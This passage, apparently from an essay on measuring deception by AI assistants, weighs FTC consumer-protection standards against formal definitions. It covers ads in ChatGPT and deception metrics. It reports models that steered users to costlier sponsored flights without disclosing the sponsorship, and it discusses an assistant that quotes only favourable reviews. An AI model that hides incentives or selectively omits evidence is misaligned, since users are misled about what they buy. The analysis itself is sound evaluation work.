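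Both systems allow puffery, exaggeration that nobody is supposed to take literally. The FTC generally leaves alone claims that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it rejected the puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase would make consumers more inclined to believe the antenna was better than others. The defence depends on whether consumers actually discount the claim. It avoids the fault of the credulous yardstick without assuming that people see through every claim.

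Calling a listener "reasonable" still doesn't fully specify the listener. Sobel notes in a footnote that a reasonable receiver could be credulous, fully rational or some mixture, and that what counts as deception depends on which. The FTC's phrase "in the circumstances" narrows the choice, since what is reasonable to believe depends on what the speaker has told people about itself. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it. A company's intention can therefore count against it, but the test doesn't require proof of intent. An evaluator could similarly use the kind of listener the assistant expected as a reason to blame the assistant, but never to excuse it.

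Sobel's definition and the FTC's test treat omissions differently. For Sobel, telling part of the truth is deceptive whenever the speaker could have told all of it. For the FTC, an omission is deceptive only if consumers need the missing information to avoid being misled by a claim or by what they reasonably expect, and it isn't enough that the information would have helped them. The selective assistant's silence about the second review would therefore matter under the FTC's test if users reasonably expected it to choose fairly between the two.

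### A label as a defence

Suppose the selective assistant adds "This answer is sponsored". Evaluators should still judge the answer by what a reasonable person ends up believing. The label can change that belief, because it is part of what the person reads. A company might argue that evaluators should now use a vigilant listener because it has disclosed its interest, but this confuses what users could work out from the label with what they do work out.

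The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, that people may read only the headline, and that a routine disclaimer may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. A seller who attracts a customer by deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* applies the same test to an advertisement's format.

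For a bad product in the two-review example, users' average belief would fall below 0.5 only if at least 52% of them noticed the label and made exactly the right correction. The others would be as badly misled as before. In the coin experiment, disclosure made estimates less accurate.

A label such as "Sponsored" also leaves out most of what a user needs to discount correctly, including how the assistant selects reviews and how many it had to choose from. Suppose the assistant read ten reviews, but a user who sees the label assumes it read two and picked the better one. A favourable report raises this user's belief that the product is good to 0.568, whereas a listener who knew about all ten would reach only 0.501. If the product is bad, the assistant still finds a favourable review 99.4% of the time, so this user's belief averages 0.566. That is higher than the 0.528 average for a user who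 saw no label and whose selective assistant had only two reviews.

A more specific disclosure, such as "I read ten reviews and the seller pays me to show you the best one", would let users make the right correction. To find out whether they do, a company would have to show the answer to some users with the disclosure and to others without it, and measure what both groups believe.

### Assistants that carry advertising

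Advertising has made these questions practical. Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free plan and low-cost Go plan. By August it had added countries including Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by mid-November ads were running in 89 countries, according to *Paid vs Earned in AI Answers* (Satish M, 2026).

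In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label ads, separate them visually from answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It calls the answers "independent and unbiased" and says it wants to keep people's trust in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks. A company that invites people to treat its assistant as impartial can't fairly argue later that sensible users would have allowed for bias. This is the best argument for judging ordinary answers by what a listener who expects impartiality would believe. It relies on what the company told its users, so nobody has to show that people are naturally gullible.

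The ads themselves call for a vigilant listener, since users who see a sponsored label have been told that somebody is selling something. But the boundary between ads and ChatGPT's own answers may become harder to notice. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an ad and start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). An evaluator would need to check whether users who were trusting ChatGPT a moment earlier become more vigilant when they start talking to the sponsored agent.

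If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't affect ChatGPT's answers, users who suspect otherwise will discount honest answers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that people have little reason to believe the promise, since chief executive Sam Altman had already changed his mind about having ads at all. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but those measures alone can't show whether users correctly regard the answers as separate from the ads or haven't thought about it.

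The promise also covers only advertising. An assistant may favour agreeable answers because people rewarded them during training, and few users know which answers were rewarded. Developers know more, but they can't write down the full policy that training produced. A listener who knows the assistant's true policy is therefore easy to define in the two-review example, but may not exist for a real assistant.

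Assistants can hide commercial incentives too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 language models to recommend flights. The prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The models rarely lied about the flights, but GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Because the experiment put the commercial instruction in the prompt, it doesn't show that ChatGPT's advertising affects its answers. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

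The vigilant-listener standard has a flaw when an assistant conceals a sponsorship. The user can't allow for a sponsorship she doesn't know about, so the assistant should not be judged as if she knew. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has already treated it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that payments determined it. They also say that users commonly assume a chatbot's answers are roughly objective, though their experiment did not measure this.

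*Just Ask for a Table*, which re-examines the flight experiment, reports that a thirty-token request from the user defeats the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Making that request may be good advice for a careful shopper, but it would be a poor reason to excuse the models, since most people who ask for a flight don't know that they also need to ask for a table.

The burden may also fall unevenly across users. In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored option 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% to users who seemed poor. In ChatGPT, however, lower-income users are apparently more likely to see ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports this finding from an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who used 91 simulated accounts. Seeing an ad doesn't mean being misled by it, but evaluators who test only one kind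 of user could miss differences like these.

### The listener inside existing measures

Researchers who measure deception by AI systems have used different listeners. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and colleagues, defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The listener is the actual target, whose beliefs are inferred from how they act. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, doesn't require intent. It counts a signal as deceptive if the signal leads the receiver to form false beliefs and act on them in ways that benefit the system. The definition doesn't specify how much the receiver knows about the system.

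Other measures have no listener. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks a model a simple question to find out what it believes, then a harder related question, and looks for inconsistent answers. Abdulhai and colleagues tested a count of false statements alongside belief misalignment, their measure of how far a conversation moves the listener from the facts. The table applies these measures and Eilat and Neeman's definition to the selective assistant's description of a bad product.

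| Measure | Listener | Verdict on the selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Count of false statements | None | Passes, because it quotes reviews accurately |
| Consistency between answers | None | Passes, if it answers both questions consistently |
| Belief misalignment | Trusts statements and has no theory of omissions | Fails if the evaluator asks about the product's quality, passes if the evaluator asks about the reviews |
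| Departure from the expected policy | Knows what policy to expect | Fails only if users expect something other than selection |

The verdict in the third row is split because belief misalignment depends on which facts the evaluator asks about. Suppose a bad product has one favourable review and one unfavourable review, and the assistant reports the favourable one. A credulous listener becomes certain about that review, and her belief that the other is favourable rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Her total error about the two reviews falls from 1.00 to 0.52, so the assistant seems to have informed her. But her belief that the product is good has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. An evaluator who asks only about the facts the assistant mentions can miss the conclusion the user draws from them.

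Abdulhai and colleagues chose belief misalignment as their measure partly because it agreed with people's ratings. It correlated at 0.788 with twenty annotators' ratings of deceptiveness in 60 conversations. This is weaker support for the choice of listener than it seems, because a measure can evidently agree well with people's ratings in these conversations without identifying who ended up further from the truth. A rival measure, based on how far the listener's belief moves in either direction, reached 0.738 even though it cannot distinguish informing from misleading. It would give every one-review report to a credulous user the same score of 0.10, whichever assistant made the report.

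### One score or several

A developer training an assistant needs a single number to improve, and a regulator has to reach a single decision. But a single score doesn't show which listener was assumed, and assuming a different one can reverse the verdict. Chandra and colleagues reported results for naive and informed users separately, and an average of the two would not have described either group.

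Separate scores also help identify what needs fixing. If real users do much worse than a listener who knows the policy, clearly explaining how the assistant selects its evidence might help. That explanation would be enough when the assistant chooses between two reviews. If the assistant picks the best of ten, explaining the policy would stop it from misleading people but would not make it useful, so the assistant also has to tell them more.

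A company could publish several scores and advertise the most flattering one. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the main score before they see the results. For a consumer assistant, a sensible choice would be the share of its intended audience who end up with a materially worse belief than an impartial answer would have given them. Evaluators should report the score for the worst-affected identifiable group next to it, following the legal treatment of targeted audiences.

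Suspicious listeners should count in proportion to how common they are among the people who use the assistant. Taking the worst score from any imaginable listener would be a mistake, because a developer who minimised the worst result would choose the selective assistant over the impartial one. In the first table, the selective assistant's worst result is an average shift of 0.028 away from the truth, with a credulous listener and a bad product. The impartial assistant's worst is 0.036, with a suspicious listener and a good product.

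Sometimes the assistant can make the choice of listener matter less. If it quotes both reviews, and all three listeners in the table accept that the quotations are accurate, they reach the same average belief, 0.462 for a bad product and 0.538 for a good one. With ten reviews, it could give the number of favourable ones and a link to them all. The user then doesn't have to guess how the assistant chose which review to mention.
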